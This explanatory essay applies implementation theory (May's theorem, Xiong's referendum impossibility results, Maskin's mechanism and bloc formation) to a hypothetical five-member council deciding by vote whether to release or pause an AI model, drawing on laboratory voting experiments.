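# Majority voting on AI release decisions: what implementation theory shows

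## The decision, the council and the basic terms

Implementation theory is a branch of economics and game theory that studies whether the rules of a decision procedure can be written so that members who each pursue their own preferred result still reach one that meets a stated standard for what the group should choose. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, traces the field to work that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960 and 1972. Eric Maskin added general results on voting and on markets in a paper that circulated from 1977 and was published in 1999. The theory is usually applied to auctions, public works and elections, but the same question arises for a body that votes on whether a developer may release an AI model.

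Interest in shared decisions of that kind grew during 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the world lacks tools for deliberately slowing frontier development, and asked the US government to support work on them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Three days later OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already objected that the real dispute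 was over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. If outsiders join the developers on such a body, its members will want different things and will need a way to decide.

### A council of five

Suppose a council of five must choose between releasing a new model and pausing it. Members 1, 2 and 3 (a government evaluator, a university laboratory and a consumer group) prefer to pause. Members 4 and 5 (the developer and a business customer) prefer release. The results depend only on how many members are on each side, so they would be the same if the developer wanted a pause and the evaluator wanted release.

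"Pause" means only that this one model stays off the market for now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a proposal that is broader and in one respect milder. It says that pacing does not mean halting training, and asks that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. The council does not vote on a general stop to AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls infeasible and undesirable.

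For simplicity, the example assumes that every member votes, strictly prefers one option to the other, and cares only about the outcome. "Self-interested" here means that each member tries to get the option it prefers, whatever its reason, so it covers a consumer group that wants a pause to protect the public as well as a developer that wants revenue. Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, use the same set-up, with two options and an odd number of voters, written as $n = 2p+1$. For the council, $p$ is 2, so a majority is $p+1$, or three.

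The designer is whoever writes the council's rules. This could be a government, a standards body, or the five members themselves before any particular model comes up, since the theory (as Serrano points out) does not need a designer separate from the participants. The rules cannot depend on the designer knowing what each member wants. If the designer knew that three of the five preferred a pause, it could order one without a vote.

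### The standard and the procedure

A preference profile lists every member's preferences. The council's profile is (pause, pause, pause, release, release). With five members and two options, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible profiles, and the designer does not know which one is true.

A social choice rule specifies which option should be chosen for each possible preference profile. Majority rule picks the option that more members prefer. Given the council's preferences, that option is a pause, and across all 32 possible profiles it is a pause in 16 and release in the other 16. Other social choice rules include "release only if at least four members prefer it" and "do whatever the developer prefers". Choosing among these rules is a judgement about what is fair or safe, which falls outside game theory.

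A preference profile records which option each member prefers, but not how strongly. Majority rule counts the consumer group and the developer equally, even if the consumer group leans only slightly towards a pause while the developer's survival depends on release. Serrano proves that no procedure of the usual kind can carry out a rule that weighs intensity. If two situations leave every member's ranking the same, the theory predicts the same behaviour in both, so the procedure cannot distinguish them.

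A mechanism is the set of rules for a decision procedure that specifies what each member may say or do and which outcome follows. Each member $i$ picks a message $m_i$ from that member's allowed set, and a function $g$ turns the five messages into an outcome. In the ordinary majority vote, the message is a single ballot marked "release" or "pause", all five members vote at once, and the option with three or more ballots wins. A roll call, in which members vote one after another and hear the earlier votes, is a different mechanism even though it counts the ballots the same way.

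Majority rule is a standard based on what members prefer, while the majority vote is a procedure that counts the ballots they cast. The two agree if everyone votes honestly. The difficulty arises because nobody can make members vote honestly.

### How members might vote

Predicting what a mechanism will produce requires predicting how people will behave in it. Two such predictions matter most for the council, and they lead to different conclusions about the same vote.

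Member 1, for example, prefers a pause. The other four members can fill in their ballots in sixteen ways. In six of those they split two against two, so member 1 is pivotal, meaning that its vote decides the outcome, and it does better by voting for a pause. In the other ten, the result is the same however member 1 votes. Voting for a pause is therefore a weakly dominant strategy for member 1, which means that it is never worse than any other choice, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to every member and its own preferred option. A procedure is called strategy-proof if reporting one's true preference is weakly dominant for every member.

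The other prediction is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only its own. Honest voting is one such equilibrium, and it produces a pause by three votes to two. If member 1 switched its vote, the model would be released, which member 1 does not want. If member 4 switched, the pause would still win, by four votes to one.

Suppose instead that all five members vote for release. Member 1 would prefer a pause, but switching its vote would only change the result from 5-0 to 4-1. The same is true for members 2 and 3. No member gains by switching alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, and the model is released even though three of the five members would prefer a pause. Kirneva and Nuñez observe that such a unanimous vote is an equilibrium whatever the members' preferences are.

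With only 32 ways for the council to vote, it is easy to check them all against its actual preferences:

| Votes for a pause | Outcome | Ways to vote | Nash equilibria among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pause | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | pause | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | pause | 10 | 1 (members 1, 2 and 3 vote for a pause) |
| 2 | release | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | release | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | release | 1 | 1 |

That makes thirteen equilibria, seven ending in a pause and six in release. When the margin is a single vote, each of the three members on the winning side is pivotal, so the vote is an equilibrium only if all three want that result. Only two members want release, so no three-to-two vote for release is an equilibrium. With a wider margin, no member is pivotal, so any ballot is a best response, even one for the option the member likes less.

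Nash equilibrium requires each member to predict correctly what the others will do. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) notes that formal justifications of the concept usually assume complete information, meaning that every member knows every other member's preferences. A member with a weakly dominant strategy can choose it without knowing the others' preferences or predicting what they will do.

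### Full and partial implementation

A mechanism fully implements a social choice rule if every equilibrium gives the outcome that the rule prescribes, and this must hold at every preference profile. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) the demand has two parts. Existence requires that some equilibrium reach each prescribed outcome, and uniqueness requires that no equilibrium reach any other. Write $f(R)$ for the option that the rule $f$ prescribes at profile $R$. Full implementation in Nash equilibrium then means that, for each of the 32 profiles,

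$$\{\,g(m) : m \text{ is a Nash equilibrium at } R\,\} = \{f(R)\}.$$

Partial implementation requires only that at least one equilibrium give the prescribed outcome. The set of equilibrium outcomes must contain $f(R)$ but may also contain the other option. The ordinary majority vote partially implements majority rule, because honest voting is an equilibrium at every profile. It does not fully implement majority rule in Nash equilibrium, because a unanimous vote for the wrong option is always an equilibrium too.

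(The vocabulary is not settled. Serrano applies "partial or weak" to a mechanism whose equilibria are all correct but which may miss some of the prescribed options, and Maskin and Sjostrom use "weak" in the same way. Majority rule with five members never prescribes more than one option, so for the council that notion and full implementation come to the same thing.)

A designer should worry about every equilibrium, even when one is both right and obvious, partly because the designer cannot see which one the members are playing. A vote of five to nil for release looks the same whether all five members want release or only two do, so the record would not show the mistake in the second case. A designer who could detect it from other evidence would already know the preferences that the vote was supposed to reveal.

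Partial implementation is also too easy to achieve, at least when members know each other's preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a procedure that shows this. In a version for the council, each member hands in a sheet listing what all five members prefer. If at least four sheets agree, the council does whatever the social choice rule prescribes for that list; otherwise it pauses. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, because one dissenting sheet changes nothing. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for all five members to submit the same false list. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of majority rule. It works equally well for a rule that does the opposite of what most members want, so achieving partial implementation is very weak evidence that a procedure is good.

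Members may also prefer a wrong equilibrium to the honest one. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which workers report whether they are beginners or experts. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert, and when all the workers are beginners, they are better off if they all lie. The council's unanimous vote for release is less worrying because members 1, 2 and 3 lose by it and would all prefer the honest result. It could still happen if each of the three expected the others to vote for release, although none of them would gain by joining in.

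Some researchers do not insist on checking every Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom remark that multiple equilibria are typically much less of a worry in work on dominant strategies. This applies to the council because each member has exactly one weakly dominant strategy, the honest ballot. If members can be relied on to use it, the vote has one predicted result at each profile, and that result is always the one majority rule prescribes. Whether the ordinary vote succeeds therefore depends on whether one expects members to use their dominant strategies or thinks they could end up in any Nash equilibrium.

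### Three views and what divides them

Defenders of the ordinary majority vote expect members to vote honestly. They think the wrong equilibria are possible in theory but rare in practice, because they require members to vote for the option they like less. Others, including Kirneva and Nuñez, keep majority rule as the standard but redesign the vote so that every equilibrium produces the majority's preferred outcome. A third group objects to majority rule itself. They argue that if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a safe one, release should need more than a bare majority, even if a mechanism could implement majority rule perfectly.

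The strength of each view depends on five things that the example has so far simplified. The council may have more than two options, such as release to a limited group of users, and there may then be no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote). Members may not know each other's preferences. They may disagree about whether the model is safe, and so about facts as well as aims. Taking part may require time, staff or money. The developer may be free to ignore the result.

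## The view that an ordinary majority vote is enough

Supporters of an ordinary majority vote argue that majority rule is the fair way to choose between two options and that members have good reason to vote honestly, so counting their ballots will give the fair result. Critics in implementation theory mostly dispute the claim about honest voting rather than the one about fairness.

### May's theorem

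Kenneth May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only social choice rule for two options that meets four conditions. The first is that the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every combination of members' preferences. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which preference, so the result would stay the same if the developer and the consumer group swapped preferences. Neutrality means that the rule treats the two options alike, so if every member's preference flipped, the result would flip too. Positive responsiveness means that an option never does worse when a member shifts toward it, and that such a shift breaks a tie in its favour.

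For the council, where ties cannot happen, counting the possible rules is enough to prove the theorem. A social choice rule assigns a pause or a release to each of the 32 profiles, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Under anonymity, only the number of members who prefer a pause can matter. That number runs from zero to five, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ rules. Under neutrality, the result for three supporters of a pause determines the result for two, four determines one, and five determines none, which leaves $2^3 = 8$ rules.

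Now suppose that one of these eight rules chose release when three members preferred a pause. By neutrality it would choose a pause when only two preferred it. If a third member then came round to a pause, the result would change from pause to release, which positive responsiveness forbids. So three supporters must be enough for a pause, four and five must be enough as well, and a single rule is left. (The computer-checked proof in *May's Theorem* covers a more general version by the economist Amartya Sen.)

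Any other rule for the council violates one of the conditions. "Do whatever the developer prefers" is neutral but not anonymous. "Release only if at least four members prefer it" is anonymous, but it violates neutrality, which people who favour such a rule for dangerous models reject on purpose.

Majority rule can also be defended on welfare grounds. If the members who gain from a decision gain as much, on average, as the others lose, majority rule gives the highest expected total payoff. *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to Douglas Rae's 1969 work. The result changes when losses tend to be larger than gains.

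### Why honest voting is safe

The ordinary majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, meaning that no member can get a better result by marking a ballot dishonestly. The reasoning about member 1's ballot extends to every member and to any odd number of voters, $n = 2p+1$. A ballot changes the result only when the other $2p$ members split evenly, $p$ against $p$, and then an honest ballot produces the option that the member prefers. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* that the same holds for any fixed threshold, such as four votes out of five. A different threshold changes only the split at which a member's ballot decides the result.

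A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, so members don't need to learn or guess anything about one another. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options, only dictatorial procedures are strategy-proof.

Dasgupta and Maskin add strategy-proofness to a list of conditions much like May's. They show that whenever any voting rule satisfies all of these conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. On this view, a designer who has two options and wants a fair, simple procedure that is hard to manipulate can just use majority rule.

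### The unanimous vote for the wrong option

However, an honest ballot gives a member a better result only when the other votes are tied. The council's unanimous vote for release is therefore a Nash equilibrium even though members 1, 2 and 3 prefer a pause, because none of the three can change the result alone.

Requiring all five votes for release would prevent the wrongful release but still allow a wrongful pause. Member 1 could block release alone, and would, so the unanimous vote for release would no longer be an equilibrium. But if all five members want release and all vote for a pause, that vote is an equilibrium, because a single member who switches still leaves four votes against release.

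### Xiong's theorem

The economist Siyang Xiong (2016), in *Designing (BREXIT) Referendum*, proved that every repair of this kind fails in some cases unless it lets a single member decide. The theorem covers what Xiong calls voting mechanisms, in which each member chooses from a finite list of messages. The list includes a vote for each option and may include other messages, such as abstaining. The outcome is always one of the two options, and chance plays no part in it.

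The procedure must also satisfy voting monotonicity, which means that if an option wins, it still wins after any one member switches to voting for it. In symbols, for every member $i$, every list of messages $m$ and each option $x$,

$$g(m) = x \;\Longrightarrow\; g(x, m_{-i}) = x,$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages of everyone except $i$. Simple majorities, supermajorities and weighted votes all qualify, and Kirneva and Nuñez judge that the class covers most of the procedures now in use. (A minimum-turnout rule can fall outside it, because one more vote for the status quo may be the vote that makes the ballot valid.)

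In all the procedures Xiong considers, voting monotonicity is enough to make an honest vote at least as good for a member as anything else the member could do. If any message from member 1 would lead to a pause, a plain vote for a pause leads to one too.

Suppose that each option is the right one at some possible profile. Then, by Xiong's first theorem, a voting mechanism can fully implement a social choice rule in Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule is dictatorial, meaning that it always prescribes whatever one particular member prefers. Counting only the dictator's ballot implements a dictatorial rule. To prove the converse, suppose that some voting mechanism fully implements a rule for the council.

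1. *Five votes for release produce release.* The rule prescribes release at some profile, so some equilibrium there ends in release. Change the members' messages, one at a time, to a vote for release. By monotonicity the outcome stays the same at every change. In the same way, five votes for a pause produce a pause.
2. *Some member can overturn a unanimous vote for release.* Take a profile at which the rule prescribes a pause. Five votes for release give the wrong outcome there, so under full implementation they cannot be an equilibrium. Some member, J, must prefer a pause and be able to get one by changing only its own message. By monotonicity a plain vote for a pause will do. A pause therefore wins when J alone votes for it.
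3. *Some member can overturn a unanimous vote for a pause.* The mirror image of the same argument gives a member, H, such that release wins when H alone votes for it.
4. *J and H are the same member.* Suppose instead that J is member 1 and H is member 2. The ballots (pause, release, release, release, release) produce a pause, because J alone votes for it. Let members 3, 4 and 5 switch to a pause. By monotonicity the pause still wins. But the ballots are now (pause, release, pause, pause, pause), where H alone votes for release, so release wins. Both cannot be true.
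5. *J always gets its way.* Suppose that J votes for a pause and release wins anyway. Let all the others switch to release. By monotonicity release still wins, yet J is now alone in voting for a pause, and step 2 established that a pause wins in that case. The same reasoning applies when J votes for release. Every equilibrium therefore ends in J's preferred option, and so the rule must prescribe that option at every profile.

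Steps 2 and 3 show why an ordinary majority vote is not enough. Full implementation requires that someone can always undo a unanimous mistake alone, in either direction, and monotonicity allows only one member to hold that power. Nobody holds it in an ordinary majority vote.

Economists already knew a simpler version of the argument for majority voting, so Xiong does not present the result as a great surprise. The theorem extends that argument to every voting rule and to any extra messages a designer might add, with no assumption about which profiles are possible. The same proof works when members do not know each other's preferences, and Xiong extends the result to equilibria in which members choose their messages at random.

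### Lotteries and looser predictions

Voting monotonicity still applies in Xiong's second theorem, which allows the mechanism to produce a lottery between the options, or any other uncertain outcome such as a second vote. The theorem requires that every member rank this outcome between getting its preferred option for certain and getting the other one for certain.

The result now needs an assumption that Xiong calls "uncertainty in swing voters". A swing voter is a member who, for all the designer knows, might prefer either option. Under the assumption, learning one member's preference never reveals the preference of another member who is a swing voter. On the council, the developer might always want release while the evaluator, the laboratory and the consumer group wait for test results. The assumption fails if the consumer group always follows the evaluator, because the evaluator's preference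 then reveals the consumer group's.

Under this assumption, such a mechanism can again fully implement only dictatorial rules in Nash equilibrium. Xiong finds that slightly more rules can be implemented when the assumption fails, but only those that let certain members each secure one of the options by acting alone.

The third theorem drops the requirement that the procedure be a vote and replaces Nash equilibrium with rationalizability. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will choose, where their choices must also be best responses to some belief, and so on. Because members no longer have to predict each other correctly, more kinds of behaviour are possible, and the designer has more outcomes to account for. Xiong proves that no mechanism with a finite list of messages, with or without lotteries, can fully implement a non-dictatorial rule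 under rationalizability.

The proof starts with a member who loses. Suppose the rule prescribes release, member 1 prefers a pause, and all rationalizable play ends in release, as implementation requires. Member 1's best response still gives it its worst outcome, so none of its other messages could do better, and all of them are rationalizable. If nobody is a dictator, every member is in this position under some preference profile. Xiong shows that each member must then have a message compatible with both a pause and release, and that if all five members sent such messages, the mechanism would have to produce both outcomes at once.

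*Designing referenda* (Xiong 2021), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, presents its results as a challenge to a conventional view, associated with May's theorem, that a designer has plenty of freedom when there are only two options. The results do not contradict the theorem, because May and Xiong asked different questions. May took the members' preferences as given, so nobody had to be persuaded to reveal them, and asked which rule treats people and options fairly. Xiong asked which rules a designer can be sure of carrying out when members choose their own messages and every equilibrium counts. Majority rule is the only rule that passes May's test, but it fails Xiong's, while a dictatorial rule passes Xiong's test but fails May's because it is not anonymous.

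(Procedures that ask members for more than a vote can escape the first two theorems, as Kirneva and Nuñez show.)

### Whether anyone would cast such a vote

Defenders of the ordinary vote can accept all of this and deny that it matters, because every wrong equilibrium on the council depends on members casting weakly dominated ballots. Release is an equilibrium outcome only if at most one member votes for a pause, so at least two of members 1, 2 and 3 must vote for the option they like less. If nobody casts a weakly dominated ballot, every member votes honestly. This is the only one of the council's thirteen equilibria that remains, and it results in a pause.

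The same restriction removes Xiong's impossibility result for Nash equilibrium, according to the review of *Designing referenda* (2021) in the MaRDI mathematics database. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) describes the restriction as conventional in voting research and defends it as mild. A voter who replaces a dominated strategy with a better one never does worse and sometimes does better, and dominated strategies are easy to identify. Kirneva and Nuñez, who go on to redesign the vote, mention a "widely held belief" that the wrong equilibria rarely arise in practice.

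Xiong had already answered this reply in the working paper. Partial implementation requires only that members be willing to vote honestly, which is easy to believe. Full implementation also requires that they never choose any other best response. If member 1 opposes release but expects the other four members to vote for it, voting for release is also a best response, because member 1's vote cannot change the outcome. Ruling out that vote requires assuming more about member 1 than that it is rational and predicts the others' votes correctly.

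Xiong also doubts that the extra assumption describes real voters. If voting takes no effort, abstaining is weakly dominated too, because it never improves on an honest vote and does worse when the race is close. Yet turnout was 62.5% in Greece's 2015 bailout referendum and 37.44% in Colombia's 2016 peace referendum. According to Xiong, people stayed home because they did not expect their votes to matter.

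The turnout figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Going to a polling station takes time, so abstaining is not a dominated strategy. The council's wrong equilibria also require members to vote for the side they oppose, and people who stay at home do not do that.

A better test would change only whether a vote can affect the result, and *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) comes closer. Participants could approve of more than one candidate, and the experimenters varied how many other ballots were still missing. In one scenario, 22.7% of participants abstained when no ballots were missing, but only 2.6% did when three were missing and an honest vote could still elect a candidate they preferred. In a second scenario, abstention fell from 25.9% to 14.8%, but the difference in how people voted was not statistically significant.

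This gives Xiong's explanation some support, since people seem more willing to make a dominated choice when their vote looks futile. But abstaining is a mild form of dominated choice. Honest voting was still the most common choice in both scenarios, at 44.2% and 62.3%, although a contest with several candidates gives people more ways to depart from honest voting than the council's ballot does.

### How small groups vote in the laboratory

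The experiment by Engelmann and colleagues comes closest to the council. They brought 130 participants to a laboratory in Nuremberg in December 2015 and put them in groups of five. Each group chose between the status quo, which paid nothing, and a project that could give each member a gain or a loss in euros. Members knew their own payoff from the project and the odds the computer had used to draw the others' payoffs, but not what those payoffs were. They could not abstain and did not know who else was in their group.

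The experiment was mainly designed to see which voting thresholds people would choose, so the number of votes the project needed varied from one to five. The votes also served as a check on whether people voted in their own interest, and 332 of the 390 votes (85%) matched the voter's interest. People who stood to lose from the project voted against it 91% of the time, and people who stood to gain voted for it 80% of the time. The overall share of votes that matched the voter's interest ranged from 71% to 92% across the five sessions.

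Confusion may account for some of the other 15%. In one of the two sessions with the lowest rates, participants did not have to answer questions checking that they understood the rules. Engelmann and colleagues also suggest that some people voted against a small gain of their own to spare others a larger loss. Overall, votes against self-interest lowered average earnings from 0.26 to 0.24 euros per decision, not counting the starting payment. In the later paper on the same experiment, Grüner and colleagues put the loss from such votes at 5–15% of the available surplus.

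An honesty rate of 85% sounds high, but it is not high enough to make a close vote reliable. Suppose that each council member votes for its own preference with probability 0.85, independently of the others. The majority's option then wins with these probabilities:

| Members who prefer a pause | Chance that the pause wins |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 71% |
| 4 of 5 | 91% |
| 5 of 5 | 97% |

With the council's actual preferences, the wrong option would win almost three times in ten. These failures would come from scattered errors, not from the equilibrium that worries Xiong. On the same assumption, a vote would be unanimous for release about once in 400 times. The calculation is only a rough guide, because officials deciding whether to release a model have more at stake than students voting over a few euros and would presumably make fewer mistakes.

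Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, provide a second measurement, from 150 participants at the University of Mannheim in groups of three. They compared four procedures, including simple majority voting. Members again knew only their own payoffs and could not abstain. Given how people actually voted, the groups' expected total payoff was 2%, 11% and 13% lower in three versions of the experiment than it would have been if everyone had voted for their own interest.

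In the fourth version it was 11% higher. In that version, one member could gain seven euros from a project that cost each of the others at most three, so members could raise the group's total by voting against their own interest. *One Man, One Bid*, an experiment that compared majority voting with a system of buying votes, also found that the losses under majority voting were close to what theory predicts.

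These results support the defenders on the main point, since most people in small groups vote for what they want most of the time. They do not settle the matter, because neither experiment made everyone sure that the vote was already decided, which is when the unanimous wrong vote is most likely to survive. Neither Engelmann and colleagues nor Hoffmann and Renes told participants what the others stood to gain or lose, so a participant could rarely be sure of the outcome.

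### The assumption that decides the dispute

The disagreement comes down to whether a member still votes honestly when it believes that its vote will not change the result. A little doubt about how the others will vote is enough to tip the balance towards honesty, provided that members care only about the outcome. Suppose that member 1 expects the other four to vote for release but thinks that each has a 1% chance of voting for a pause instead. The chance that the four split evenly is

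$$6 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.0006,$$

or about 1 in 1,700. That is tiny, but an honest ballot costs nothing, so it is now strictly better than a vote for release. If the chance for each of the other four were 15%, as the Nuremberg votes would suggest, they would split evenly about one time in ten. Member 1 would then have a substantial reason to be honest, and an expected unanimous vote for release would quickly fall apart.

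The weak point is the proviso. With odds of 1 in 1,700, any private benefit from voting for release that was worth more than a 1,700th of the value of a pause would outweigh the case for honesty. The university laboratory might want to stay on good terms with a developer that gives it access to models, or a member might dislike being the only one to object. Participants in the Nuremberg experiment voted anonymously, so they had no such reason to please anyone. The defenders' assumption is also reasonable for a council that votes by secret ballot, but it is much less safe for one whose members vote in public, expect a lopsided result and have something to gain from being on the winning side.

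## The view that the vote must be redesigned so that every equilibrium is right

Some theorists accept majority rule as the standard but do not want to rely on members voting honestly when they believe their votes cannot matter. They look for procedures in which an honest vote always has some chance of changing the result, so that nobody has a reason to go along with a wrong unanimous vote. They start from a theorem by Eric Maskin, which shows that majority rule can be implemented by a procedure in which every equilibrium is right.

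### Maskin's theorem

The theorem concerns full implementation in Nash equilibrium and rests on two conditions that a social choice rule may or may not meet. (The proof in Maskin's 1977 working paper was incomplete, and other economists supplied full ones in the 1980s, according to Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*.)

Maskin monotonicity requires that a chosen option still be chosen after members' rankings change, as long as it falls behind no other option in anyone's ranking. No veto power requires that an option ranked first by all members but one be among those chosen. Maskin proved that a procedure can fully implement a rule only if the rule is monotonic. He also proved that, with at least three members, every rule that meets both conditions has a procedure that fully implements it.

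To see why monotonicity is necessary, suppose that the members' messages form a Nash equilibrium that ends in a pause, and that their preferences then change so that a pause does not fall behind release for anyone. A member who had no reason to change its message before still has none, so the same messages remain an equilibrium and still produce a pause. If every equilibrium is to be right, the rule must still prescribe a pause. A rule that released a model when three members supported release but paused it when four did would violate both monotonicity and May's positive responsiveness.

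Majority rule passes both tests on the council. If it prescribes a pause, at least three members prefer a pause, and they will still prefer it after any change that doesn't lower a pause in anyone's ranking. If four of the five members rank an option first, that option has a majority. Majority rule passes the second test for any odd number of members from three up, because all members but one are always a majority.

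Some procedure therefore fully implements majority rule, although the ordinary majority vote does not. This is compatible with Xiong's impossibility theorem, which covers votes in which extra support never hurts an option. Maskin's procedure requires members to submit much more than a vote.

### The general mechanism and its integer game

Maskin proved the second half of the theorem by describing a mechanism that works for any suitable rule. In the version Sönmez sets out, applied to the council, each member hands in a sheet with three entries: a list of what all five members prefer, one option, and a whole number. Three rules turn the sheets into a decision.

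1. *Everyone agrees.* If all five sheets are identical and name the option that majority rule prescribes for the list, the council adopts that option.
2. *One member dissents.* If four sheets agree in this way and one differs, the dissenter gets the option it named only if the other four list it as preferring the opposite. Otherwise the option on the four sheets stands.
3. *Anything else.* The member who wrote the highest number gets the option it named, and a tie goes to the member who comes first in the numbering.

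Suppose all five members hand in the true list and name a pause. Members 1, 2 and 3 have what they want. If member 4 names release instead, the other sheets already show that member 4 prefers release, so the pause stands under the second rule. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that all five hand in a false list under which release is the right answer. The list must show at least three supporters of release, but only two members really support it, so the list misdescribes member 1, 2 or 3. That member can dissent and name a pause. Because the others listed that member as preferring release, the objection succeeds under the second rule, and the false consensus fails.

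The third rule covers the remaining cases. When one sheet already differs from the rest, any of the other four members can break the agreement, write a higher number than everyone else and get the option it prefers. This can be an equilibrium only if those four already prefer the result, and an option that four of five prefer is the majority's option. When the council is split three to two, some member would always rather write a higher number, and since there is no highest number, there is no equilibrium.

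Critics have objected to this device for decades. *An experiment on Nash implementation* (Cabrales, Charness and Corchón, 2003) quotes the economist Matthew Jackson, who complained of "unnatural" features in such proofs, and John Moore, who criticized the use of "some unconvincing device such as an integer game". The integer game removes bad equilibria by creating a contest with no equilibrium, and the theory does not predict what people would do in such a contest. A council that released a model because the developer had written the largest number would also struggle to justify the decision to the public.

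The usual fix is to let members choose from only a few numbers and have the sum pick the winner. That makes the procedure playable, but it creates equilibria in which members choose their messages at random and the outcome may be wrong.

Maskin and Sjostrom write that mechanisms like Maskin's are not meant to be realistic and that anyone applying the theory would look for simpler ones. They also describe shortcuts, such as having each member report only its own preference and one neighbour's instead of everybody's.

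### Why the theorem needs three members

Some decisions about a model might involve only a developer and a regulator, and Maskin's second rule cannot work with two members. If their sheets differ, nothing shows which of them departed from the truth, whereas on the council four matching sheets show who dissented. The no-veto-power condition also becomes too strong, because "all members but one" is then a single member, and each could insist on its own favourite.

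The difficulty extends beyond this mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom give a proof, credited to Maskin and to Hurwicz and Schmeidler, that when there are two members, only dictatorial rules can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium. The result assumes that the members may have any strict preferences and that the rule never picks an option if both members prefer another.

With two options, one of the two members must be able to get a pause whatever the other does. Otherwise there would be a pair of messages from which neither could get a pause by changing its own message, and that pair would be an equilibrium ending in release even if both wanted a pause. By the same argument, one of them must be able to get release whatever the other does. If the regulator could always get a pause and the developer could always get release, then whenever the regulator wanted a pause and the developer wanted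 release, one of them would always have a reason to change its message, so there would be no equilibrium. Both powers must therefore belong to the same member, who is a dictator.

Under a familiar rule, a model is released only if both sides sign. If both want release but each expects the other not to sign, neither gains by signing alone, and the model is not released. Lotteries may help prevent this. Kirneva and Nuñez list a 2021 paper by Laslier, Núñez and Sanver on the two-person problem among recent work on mechanisms that use lotteries as a threat.

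### A laboratory test

Cabrales and colleagues tested a version of Maskin's mechanism at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They ran four sessions with 15 participants each. In each session, participants played ten rounds in groups of three, and no group met twice.

Each round began with a card drawn from a box of five red, four green and three yellow cards. Everyone saw the colour, which determined how each of the three people in a group ranked three options. Each person then announced a colour, an option and a number from one to three. If all three announced the same colour, the group got the option the experimenters had assigned to that colour. A single person who announced a different colour could change the result only in certain cases. If all three announced different colours, the sum of their numbers decided whose option won. Participants were paid for one round picked at random,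 earning 500, 1,000 or 1,500 pesetas depending on the option.

The test was demanding because the right option was always the worst one for somebody in the group, and that person had nothing to lose by lying. So in two of the four sessions, the experimenters fined a lone dissenter 100 or 200 pesetas if the objection did not change the result.

Groups chose the right option in 68 of 100 decisions without the fine and in 80 of 100 with it. Someone who could not see the card and always chose the option assigned to red would have been right about 42% of the time, so the mechanism did extract useful information. But most of the successes did not come about as the theory predicts. Participants played a Nash equilibrium of the kind the mechanism relies on in only 13 of the 68 correct decisions without the fine and 20 of the 80 with it.

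Cabrales and colleagues suggest that many people dislike risk and like telling the truth, even when they lose a little by it. The mechanism worked better than its critics expected, but if this explanation is right, people who like telling the truth would also vote honestly in an ordinary majority vote, and the mechanism would be unnecessary.

### Bloc formation

Kirneva and Nuñez wanted to avoid using the integer game. They present bloc formation as the first mechanism without it in which everyone acts at once and every Nash equilibrium gives the majority's option.

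Each member votes and nominates $p$ other members (two on the council). A bloc is a group of at least $p+1$ members who all vote for the same option and nominate only people inside the group. If a bloc forms, its option wins. Two blocs can't support different options, because each contains a majority.

If no bloc forms, a lottery decides. The council's five members make ten nominations between them, and the chance of a pause is the share of those nominations that went to members who voted for a pause:

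$$\Pr(\text{pause}) = \frac{\text{nominations received by members who voted for a pause}}{np}.$$

The right result is easy to reach. Members 1, 2 and 3 vote for a pause and nominate one another, which makes them a bloc. None of the three wants to change their vote or nominations, and members 4 and 5 cannot break up the bloc because they are not in it.

To see why the wrong result is not an equilibrium, take an example from Kirneva and Nuñez in which all five members vote for release and make these nominations:

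| Member | Nominates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 |

Members 1, 4 and 5 form a bloc, and so do all five members together. If member 1 switches its vote to a pause, neither group is a bloc any more, because the remaining members have nominated member 1, which no longer votes with them. The decision then goes to the lottery. Member 1 has four of the ten nominations, so its switch raises the chance of a pause from zero to 40%.

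Kirneva and Nuñez prove that someone can always do this. Whenever blocs form, the smallest is contained in all the others, and any of its members can break every bloc by changing its own vote. The smallest bloc has at least three members and only two council members want release, so at least one member of the bloc wants a pause. That member has at least one nomination from inside the bloc. Under the rules, when everyone votes for release, at least one member can therefore secure a 10% chance of a pause by switching alone.

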